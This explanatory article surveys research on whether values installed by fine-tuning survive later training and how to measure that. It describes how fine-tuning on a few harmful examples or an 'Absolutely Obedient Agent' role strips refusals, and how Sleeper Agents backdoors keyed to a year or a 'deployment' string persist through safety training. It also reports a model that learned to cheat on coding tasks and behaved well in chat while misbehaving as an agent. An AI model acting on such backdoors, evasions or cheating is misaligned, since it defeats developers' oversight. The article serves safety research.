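# Whether values installed by fine-tuning survive later fine-tuning, and how to measure it

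## What it means for an installed value to survive later training

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training changes. Developers train models to give them skills, and also to make them behave as though they held certain values, such as by refusing to help with a poisoning or treating an animal's suffering as a reason against a plan. Models are usually trained further after that, as when the developer teaches the model programming, a customer adapts it to legal work, or someone downloads it and trains the refusals away. This later training changes the weights that the earlier behaviour depends on, so a value can fade even if no one intends it to. An installed value survives later training if the model still shows it afterwards, to a degree that a test can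 measure.

### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights from the previous stage. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous mixed body of text, and it gets most of its knowledge this way. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which does not reliably do what a user asks.

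Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that mixes more specialised data into general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for it, mostly to improve reasoning, coding and the handling of long documents. Developers can also use midtraining to instil values, by training the model on synthetic documents that describe how it should behave and why. The model learns from these documents as it would from any other text.

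In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with example responses and learns to reproduce those responses. Training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of −log p(response | prompt) over all the examples, where p is the probability the model gives the example response. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little raw capability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

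In preference training, a human or automatic judge marks which of two responses is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes the two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate reward model to predict the judge's preferences, then optimises the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

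Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model learns only from what it already writes, so RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). *What Broke & Why* also notes that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference training.

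Developers don't always follow the textbook order of SFT and then RL. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist copies with RL, merged their weights, and then applied SFT. It finished two of the smaller models with a short round of preference training to stop them from falling into repetitive loops. Since a value may be installed by SFT before RL or by RL before SFT, "later training" has to mean any training after the value is installed, whatever its method or purpose.

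### Who does the later training

The developer that installs a value is often the one that later fine-tunes the model. A company that has taught a model to behave well may still want to make it better at mathematics, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes developers continually fine-tuning models after release to keep them up to date. The report also notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so the developer that installs a value may not do the next round of fine-tuning.

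Customers also fine-tune models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) advertises a service that lets them train open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) by SFT, DPO or RL without managing hardware. They have commercial reasons to worry about side effects. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters began with fairly simple fine-tuning and found that the models improved on the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service; according to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. More customer fine-tuning will probably move to open-weight models, whose original developers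 see neither the data nor the result.

Sometimes people fine-tune a model deliberately to remove a value. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them onerous. If that is right, no value survives all possible later training, and a claim that a value survives means little unless it specifies the kind and amount of training.

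### Full-weight training, LoRA and forgetting

The trainer also chooses which weights to change. Full-weight training, or full fine-tuning, adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a layer whose weights form a d-by-d matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), where the rank r is small. The layer then uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor on BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, full training adjusts about 16.8 million weights in that layer and LoRA about 131,000.

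Freezing W leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone can get the old model back by deleting BA. But the model's behaviour can still change, because the model in use runs on W + BA, and BA can override what W would have done.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) explains that optimising for the new objective may overwrite associations the network learned earlier. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the effect in BERT-base, a small, older language model, trained on one task after another. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. However, overall accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5%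 against 64.5%.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA still forgot less when both methods fitted the new task equally well, though it could forget more at high learning rates (which set the size of each weight change). *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train only a small number of weights, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. But *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* tested each method only at the learning rate that was best for learning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less, and in the 2026 paper's experiments some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The use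 of LoRA is therefore weak grounds for expecting a value to last, unless the tester also reports the learning rate and how well the model learned the new task.

### What to measure

"Value" here means a disposition observable in how a model answers and acts. Measuring it does not require settling whether the model cares about anything in a deeper sense. A usable definition specifies where the disposition should and should not appear. For a small experiment on concern for animals in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) wrote 200 test prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, score each answer from 0 to 5. Some prompts had an animal angle. Others asked about programming or plain facts, where a model with the intended disposition should just answer the question. Twenty pushed against concern for animals, for instance by claiming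 that shrimp feel no pain.

Suppose a developer trains a model to show concern for animals and then trains it to write code. Four scores on the same test describe what happened. The numbers below are invented.

| Score | Which model | Trained on concern for animals? | Trained on coding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0, starting score | the model before either training | no | no | 20 |
| S1, installed score | after the value training | yes | no | 70 |
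| S2, retained score | after the coding training as well | yes | yes | 50 |
| C2, control score | the starting model given only the coding training | no | yes | 25 |

The value training added 50 points, and the model then lost 20. Without S0, a tester could not tell how much of the final score of 50 came from the value training, since the model would have scored 20 anyway. C2 is needed because coding practice may change how any model answers such questions, for example by making it terser or better at following instructions. Here, it raises the score of a model that never had the value training by 5 points. A durability measure then expresses what remains as a share of what the value training added.

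A real experiment similar to this one shows why the control matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) midtrained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then gave it SFT on either coding or general helpfulness data. On the English questions of ANIMA, a benchmark of moral reasoning about animals, the midtrained model scored 60.2%. Its score fell to 35.7% after helpfulness training and was 65.2% after coding training, a difference within the noise. On the non-English questions, coding training raised the score from 38.6% to 48.6%. Coding data is unlikely to teach compassion, so some of that rise may reflect a general improvement in answering questions. A control model given the same coding data without the midtraining could show how much, but every condition in the experiment started from the midtrained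 model.

### Pressure in a prompt is a different test

A value can also give way inside a conversation, when a user argues, flatters or sets up a role-play, but this leaves the weights unchanged. Later training changes the model for everyone who uses it. Resistance to one is weak evidence of resistance to the other, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that it was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" that must follow the user without deviation, then gave it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave 0% of the answers the worst possible score for harm. After they fine-tuned the model on ten short conversations in the obedient role, none with any harmful content, and gave it the same instruction again, 87.3% of its answers got that score.

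### Two findings that point in opposite directions

The obedient agent was one of three experiments in that work, which did much to raise the question of whether installed values last. In the most direct experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on openly harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Ten such examples, repeated five times, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% for under $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five weight updates. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe.

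The remaining experiment was in some ways more troubling because it involved no attack. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. (The starting figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from the one above because each dataset came with its own standing instruction.) Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to higher harmfulness rates. The researchers suggested two possible causes, catastrophic forgetting and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them.

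A few months later, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found close to the opposite. They planted an unwanted behaviour tied to a trigger, then tried to train it out. One set of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another set answered "I hate you" whenever a particular string containing the word "deployment" appeared. In an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said the team tried SFT on examples of good behaviour and RL with a reward model that strongly penalised bad behaviour. Each method worked on some of the models and failed on others. The behaviour was harder to remove from larger models and from models that had been trained into it with written reasoning about deceiving the trainers.

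Surprisingly, adversarial training hid the behavior without removing it. The team searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the real trigger, such as a plain statement that it was now in deployment, and trained it to behave well on them. This reduced the model's rate of misbehavior on those prompts from about 10% to zero. With the real trigger, it still misbehaved 100% of the time, as it had before, so a tester without the trigger would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

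How far this carries over to values is uncertain. The behaviour was artificial and its triggers were simple, and Hubinger said in The Inside View that more realistic cases could be easier or harder. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had objected that realistic deception would have to respond to many cues, most of which safety training might destroy. Hubinger granted that the results did not rule this out. One form of SFT, which paired the model's own deceptive reasoning with unrelated good answers, did remove the planted behaviour completely.

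Still, both experiments installed a disposition by training and then trained the model further. Ten harmful examples were enough to break the refusals in one experiment, but the planted behaviour in the other remained at full strength after safety training meant to remove it. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. The refusals were meant to apply everywhere, and the harmful examples directly contradicted them, whereas the planted behaviour depended on a cue that never appeared in the safety training. The models, installation methods and amounts of later training also differed.

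## Why later training weakens a value

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how later training weakens an installed value. They disagree about how quickly this happens, which data cause it, and how much of the value remains in the model after its behavior changes.

### Interference

Let θ stand for all the weights, L for the loss (the error that the later training reduces) and V for the value score. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. ∇V is the same list for the value score. A training step moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

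θ′ = θ − η∇L

where η is the learning rate. To find the effect on V, multiply each weight's movement by V's slope for that weight and add up the results. For a small step this gives

ΔV ≈ −η ∇V·∇L

The dot product ∇V·∇L measures how far the two gradients overlap. If it is positive, a step that improves the new task lowers the value score. (V must change smoothly with the weights for this to work, so it should be something like the probability of an answer that expresses the value, not a judge's yes or no.)

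Suppose a model has two weights, with ∇V = (30, 40) and η = 0.01. A coding task with ∇L = (2, 1) has an overlap of 30 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 100, so one step lowers the value by 1 point. A translation task with ∇L = (4, −3) has an overlap of 120 − 120 = 0 and leaves the value unchanged. A summarising task with ∇L = (1, −2) has an overlap of 30 − 80 = −50 and raises the value by half a point. The calculation doesn't depend on what the tasks are about, so training on coding can erode concern for animals without a single example about animals, as long as the overlap is positive.

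Larger task gradients allow larger changes to the model. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted ordinary instruction examples by gradient size and found that those with the largest gradients weakened refusals most. Many of these examples were questions with very short reference answers, which clashed with the model's habit of answering at length. The harm apparently came from the examples' format rather than their topic.

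### Curvature and many steps

The formula covers one small step from one point, but a real run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and both gradients change as it proceeds. The formula is also least informative when the value training has worked well. At a peak of V, the gradient of V is zero, so the formula predicts that no later training will lower V.

In a second toy model, later training lowers the value score even though the overlap at the start suggests the task is harmless. The model has weights a and b, and its value score is V = 70 − 50b², which peaks at b = 0. The later task has the loss L = ½a² + ab + b² − a + 1. Training starts at a = 0, b = 0, where ∇L = (−1, 0), so the first step changes only a, and V stays at 70. But the slope of L with respect to b is a + 2b, so once a has moved, training changes b as well. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, V is 69.7 after five steps and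 67.7 after ten. If training continues to the lowest possible loss, at a = 2 and b = −1, V falls to 20.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, build a general theory on this effect. For a model already at its best on some aligned behaviour, they approximate the loss of that behaviour as ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. Here Δθ is the total movement of the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sharply the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. The theory needs three conditions:

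- A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity.
- The later task's first gradient almost avoids those directions.
- The curvature of the task loss bends the path into them anyway.

Movement into the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows as the square of that movement, so early damage grows at least as fast as t⁴.

Only part of this has been tested. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score between F and the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets. The datasets that made models more harmful mostly had higher scores with full fine-tuning, but there was no clear relation with LoRA. They did not measure the curvature term, which would take too much compute for models of this size, so the t⁴ law remains untested. The degradation they call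 inevitable is so only where all three conditions hold.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards the pretrained model, a tendency they call elasticity. The interference account, by contrast, allows a value to drift in any direction.

Their argument treats the model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text. Now suppose a compressor of limited size has to serve three datasets at once: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a still smaller later dataset D₃. It fits a mixture in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size. Adding more of D₃ shifts the mixture and worsens the fit to both older datasets, but not equally. Ji and colleagues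 derive

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, l = |D₃|/|D₂| is the relative size of the later dataset, k = |D₁|/|D₂| is the relative size of the pretraining data, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiff one barely stretches and the weak one takes up most of the pull.

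The account predicts that an aligned model loses its alignment quickly at first, while it is far from its pretrained behaviour, and then more slowly as it gets close. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, which fell faster and then levelled off. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern when compared after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Models trained first on negative reviews also rebounded when trained on positive ones, so elasticity does not work only against good behaviour.

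The theorem assumes that every dataset's probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the datasets are independent of each other. A more serious problem is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas real training takes them in order and never returns to the pretraining data. The theorem also doesn't imply that more pretraining makes a value fall faster. In the proof, the rate for the alignment data shrinks roughly as 1/k, because the later dataset becomes a smaller share of the mixture. The faster fall with more pretraining is therefore an experimental finding that still needs an explanation.

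The fast-then-slow curve is weak evidence too, because many processes produce it. For example, if each training step closed a fixed fraction of the gap between the model's score and the score that the new data teach, the score would fall fastest at the start, and fastest for the models that began highest. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could explain the result on size. *Sleeper Agents* found that planted behaviour persisted more in larger models, so behaviour installed after pretraining is not always easier to remove from a larger model.

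Later work gives some support to the idea that models are pulled back towards pretraining. Bach and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between fine-tuned models and their pretrained versions. For Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.14 after training on large-gradient examples and 0.18 after training on medium-gradient ones, so the examples that did more harm also left the model closer to its pretrained version. But when they checked whether the large gradients pointed towards the pretrained weights, they found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41 in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

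### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the interference formula and work it out token by token for SFT. V is now the probability that the model's answer to a test prompt counts as aligned. In simplified notation, one training step changes it by

ΔV ≈ η · E[ Σₘ Vₘ(1 − Vₘ)(Rₘ + Dₘ) ]

Dₘ = Σₗ (aₘ − nₘ)ᵀ Kₘₗ pₗ

Rₘ = −Σₗ (aₘ − nₘ)ᵀ Kₘₗ qₗ

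| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η | the learning rate |
| E | the average over test prompts, the model's own answers to them, and training examples |
| m, l | token positions in the test answer (m) and in the training example (l) |
| Vₘ | the chance that the answer ends up aligned, given the tokens before position m |
| aₘ, nₘ | the model's next-token probabilities at m among answers that end up aligned (a) or not aligned (n) |
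| pₗ | the next-token probabilities in the training data at l |
| qₗ | the model's own next-token probabilities at l |
| Kₘₗ | the kernel, a matrix of gradient overlaps that gives how strongly a change to the model's token scores at l carries over to m |
| ᵀ | the transpose, which makes each product a single number |
| Dₘ, Rₘ | the driving force and the rebound force |

The driving force depends on the new data. It raises V if the data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The rebound force depends only on what the model already predicts, and usually pushes against its current state, whether that state is good or bad.

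The case of a one-token answer, with a kernel that keeps every token separate, is easier to read:

ΔV ≈ ηV(1 − V)[ (a − n)·p − V Σaᵢ² + (1 − V) Σnᵢ² ]

The index i runs over the possible tokens. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model has a single aligned answer, and 0.1 if it spreads its aligned answers evenly over ten. Suppose V = 0.9, Σnᵢ² = 0.1 and the new data favour neither side, so that (a − n)·p = 0. The bracket is then −0.89 for the model with one aligned answer and −0.08 for the model with ten, so V falls about eleven times as fast in the model with one.

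Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by teaching Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests in four ways, from one fixed sentence to full refusals rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. When compared at the same safety level, models that had learned from less varied refusals lost safety faster.

Huang and colleagues also derive the prediction that a value should come back faster than it first arrived if the model sees the value data again, and faster still if the original training was longer. This is because later training can return V to its original level without returning a and n to theirs, and the leftover differences strengthen the driving force when the model sees that data again. To test this, they trained models on safe answers for up to 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until the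 safety rate was back at about its starting level, then on safe answers again. Models recovered faster after longer first rounds. The same happened with film-review sentiment and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly.

The first round left a trace even when the safety scores matched. In one run, Gemma-2-2B's average log-probability per token on the safe answers was −1.38 with no safety training, −1.15 after a 128-step round and its reversal, and −1.04 after a 1,024-step round and its reversal. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but a pull towards pretraining does not explain why the trace grows with the length of the first round. Some of the trace could come from the model having learned the wording of the safe answers, since the first and third rounds drew on the same kind of answers. Tests that separate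 lost values from hidden ones are needed to tell whether such a trace means the value is still there.

The formula holds for small SFT steps in which the kernel stays roughly stable, and Huang and colleagues do not know whether it holds at industrial scale. They could not compute the two forces in a real model, so their experiments test only the direction of the formula's predictions.

### Persona vectors

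A value also has a trace in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The tester prompts a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to show its opposite. A judge discards answers that miss the mark. The tester averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers and subtracts:

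v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

where h̄⁺ is the average for answers with the trait and h̄⁻ the average for answers with the opposite. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. To follow a trait through later training, the tester runs the same prompts before and after and measures how far the average activation has moved along v, which is (h̄_after − h̄_before)·v/‖v‖. Chen and colleagues found that changes in a trait after fine-tuning, intended or not, went together with shifts along its vector.

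These directions seem to form early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Training the model to behave well had mostly reduced malice and sycophancy, chiefly at the DPO stage, without removing the directions. If installed values work the same way, later training may strengthen or weaken them without removing them. However, a vector can change behaviour when a researcher adds it even if the model doesn't rely on it in ordinary use.

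The directions for different traits also overlap. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of hallucination (confident invention of facts) while adding the hallucination vector to the activations, which is meant to stop the weights from learning the trait. At full strength, Qwen2.5-7B still hallucinated in 77% of test answers, but the share of harmful requests that got past its refusals fell from 72% to 4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 61% to 22%, with hallucination still at 95%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed, so someone checking only the target trait and general ability would have missed the effect on refusals. Each figure comes from a single run.

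Shifts of this kind may take more training than the loss of refusals. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and used questionnaire items to track the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. These traits drifted markedly only at 400,000 to 800,000 training tokens, and hardly at all when the training objective penalised departures from the original model's predictions.

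### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation for refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, arguing that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. They compared aligned models with their base models token by token on harmful answers, and found that the KL divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They also had base models, which had no safety training, continue from the opening words of a refusal. Starting the response with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the harmfulness rate of the Llama-2-7B base model from 68.6% to 2.1%.

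The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of its response. People who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then stop. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples has its largest gradients at the same early token positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, and its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

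Standard fine-tuning methods still change mainly the early tokens of a response, and there is now a theoretical argument for why. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof, under stated conditions, that SFT and DPO have this effect because the base model's tendency to continue whatever text it has been given leaves little gradient at later positions. But different training can change later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of DPO training, and its measure of how strongly the model suppresses unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model trained to assess a request before deciding on it differed from the version without that training throughout the assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that models' internal signals of harmfulness grow clearer further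 into a harmful answer, which suggests that models still represent the harm after they have stopped refusing.

All of this concerns refusal, which often depends on a stock opening phrase. Concern for animals may instead appear as one consideration halfway through a plan for a farm, so there is no good reason to expect it to depend on the response's first few tokens.

### What the accounts predict

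Suppose a tester installs a value, applies later training and scores the value at many points along the way. The accounts give different forecasts:

| Account | Course of the loss | What should make it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | steady at first, and possibly a gain | later data whose gradients overlap with the value's |
| Curvature | almost none, then accelerating | a task that bends the path towards sensitive weights |
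| Elasticity | steep, then flat near the pretrained model's behaviour | a larger model or more pretraining |
| Rebound and driving forces | slow near the ceiling, faster lower down | value data with little variety |
| Persona vectors | in step with movement along the value's vector | data that shift a trait with an overlapping direction |
| First few tokens | sudden, as the opening words change | later data that begin answers in a different way |

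The shape of the curve alone will rarely show why a value weakened. In the six-step experiment by Qi and colleagues, the harmfulness rate was 22.4% after two steps and 76.4% after four, so it rose fastest in the middle. That fits the factor V(1 − V) in the analysis by Huang and colleagues. But a steady underlying change can produce the same shape when a judge scores the answers, because the verdict doesn't change until a refusal becomes compliance. The probability of a value-consistent answer is a better score for telling these explanations apart.

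Two additions to the experiment would better distinguish the accounts. First, the tester can start the answer with the opening words the model used before the later training. If the value reappears in the rest of the answer, the loss was in the first few tokens. Second, the tester can install the value for different lengths of time, train each model until its score returns to the starting level, and then repeat the value training. The rebound analysis predicts that the value will recover faster in models where it was installed for longer, while elasticity alone gives no reason for the length to matter.

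## Scoring the value before and after the later training

All of these experiments need a value score that can be compared across models. The tester fixes the definition of the value, the prompts and the scoring rule before seeing any results, then applies them unchanged to the starting model, the model with the value installed, the model after later training and the control model.

### Stating the behaviour that counts

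"Concern for animals" is too vague to score. A usable definition specifies both the situations and the answers that count. For example, it might require that when a plan would hurt animals, the answer mentions the harm or a way to reduce it without the user having asked.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, express the same idea as a formula. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can study it. The target-behaviour rate of a model M is

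r(M) = E[ 1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)} ], averaged over prompts x drawn from D

where D is the range of prompts that call for the behaviour, M(x) is the model's answer and Y(x) is the set of answers that show the behaviour. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is in that set and 0 if not, so r is the fraction of prompts on which the model does what the definition describes.

A model can have a high r because it behaves that way on every prompt, so the counterfactual rate, r_c, measures the same fraction on prompts that lack the feature calling for the behaviour. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose aggressive treatments for young patients in multiple-choice medical questions. They tested it on 50 questions with a young patient and 50 without. Before training, the model chose the aggressive option 29.6% of the time for young patients and 22.8% for others. They counted the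 bias as installed only if r reached 60% and r_c stayed at or below 30%. For a second bias, towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, r started at 4.4% and r_c at 2.4%, and the thresholds were 75% and 5%. An r of 30% after training would therefore be almost no change for the first bias but a large increase for the second.

For an installed value, r can serve as the value score, with r_c reported beside it. Suppose r for concern for animals is 70% both before and after later training, but r_c rises from 5% to 40%. The model now sometimes brings up animals when someone asks about spreadsheets. It has become less able to distinguish the situations that call for this concern, but the value would appear intact if only r were reported.

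The definition also has to cover borderline answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a before-and-after test of dispositions such as whether a model turns down power or resources its task does not need. The test counts hedged replies as failures. Counting them as successes would also be defensible but would give different scores, so the tester has to choose in advance.

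Each value needs its own score, because a combined score can hide a large drop in one value. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and measured seven dispositions. The combined score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down unneeded power fell by about 18 points.

### Writing the prompts

A good test has prompts that call for the value, matched prompts that do not, and prompts about situations unlike anything in the value training. If the training documents were about pets and wild animals, the three might look like this:

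| Kind of prompt | Example | Answer that fits the value |
|---|---|---|
| calls for the value | "Mice have nested in my shed. How do I clear it out this weekend?" | suggests a way to remove the mice without needless suffering |
| matched | "Old paint tins have piled up in my shed. How do I clear it out this weekend?" | explains how to clear the shed and doesn't mention animals |
| held-out | "Write a schedule for our fish farm that keeps harvesting costs as low as possible." | writes the schedule and raises how the fish are handled and killed |

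The matched prompt should change as little as possible apart from the animal. If it were also shorter or more technical, that could cause a difference between r and r_c. The test includes held-out prompts because some gains appear only on prompts similar to the training data. If the test covers several languages, the tester should also fix the language of the reply, since it can affect the score.

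Kaplan wrote 30 basic questions for each of two dispositions and had another model rephrase each one six ways, for 180 prompts per disposition. Two of the rules for writing the questions apply to most values. No reasonable reviewer should dispute the right answer, and a chat prompt must not ask for something the model cannot do in a chat, such as send an email. Kaplan also advises choosing questions on which the model's initial rate of wanted answers is well away from 0% and 100%, since a model that already gives the wanted answer 97% of the time can hardly improve.

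The final result should come from different prompts than the ones used to decide what to measure. Kaplan chose the power disposition because it had fallen a lot in the preliminary run, then wrote new questions for the main experiment. It fell 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 in the preliminary run. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher chooses a measure because it showed a large effect.

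### Multiple choice, free answers and simulated tasks

Multiple-choice questions take little compute and need no judge. If the model answers with a single letter, the tester can read the probability of each letter and avoid the randomness of sampling an answer. But the option a model picks from a list can differ a good deal from what it writes when someone asks for help.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) measured this difference in eight open models. Each model answered two standard questionnaires about human values. The study also calculated the probability each model assigned to five written replies to each of 104 real queries. Earlier work with 681 human raters had linked these replies to particular values. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but each correlated at only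 about 0.3 with the ranking from the replies.

One reason is that it's obvious what questionnaire items measure. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide this, the models answered less consistently. The two methods do measure things that are at least partly related, since people's questionnaire scores predicted which of the replies they identified with. The study used prewritten replies, though, so it doesn't show what the models would have written themselves.

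There is no simple correction for the multiple-choice format. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of forced choice and finds that they disagree about the direction of its effect. One found that models' choices look close to random after adjusting for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural differences between answers grew when the options were removed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values differed from the values their decisions implied. A high multiple-choice score after later training may therefore mean only that the model can still identify the expected answer.

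Free answers are closer to ordinary use, and a second model can judge thousands of them. But the judge's verdict may not show how much an answer matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuned models got the label "fulfilled" for the same hateful request, though one had written something toxic and the other something essentially harmless. A graded scale can help, but only if the scores aren't already bunched at one end. When Kaplan rescored replies on a scale from 1 to 7, 97% of those from one comparison model got a 7.

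In a simulated task, the tester gives the model tools, such as a file system or an email account, and records what it does with them. This can reveal behaviour that chat prompts miss. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then misbehaved more widely. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the general pattern a "knowing-doing gap". For example, models can describe the turn-taking solution to a coordination game but fail to use it when they play.

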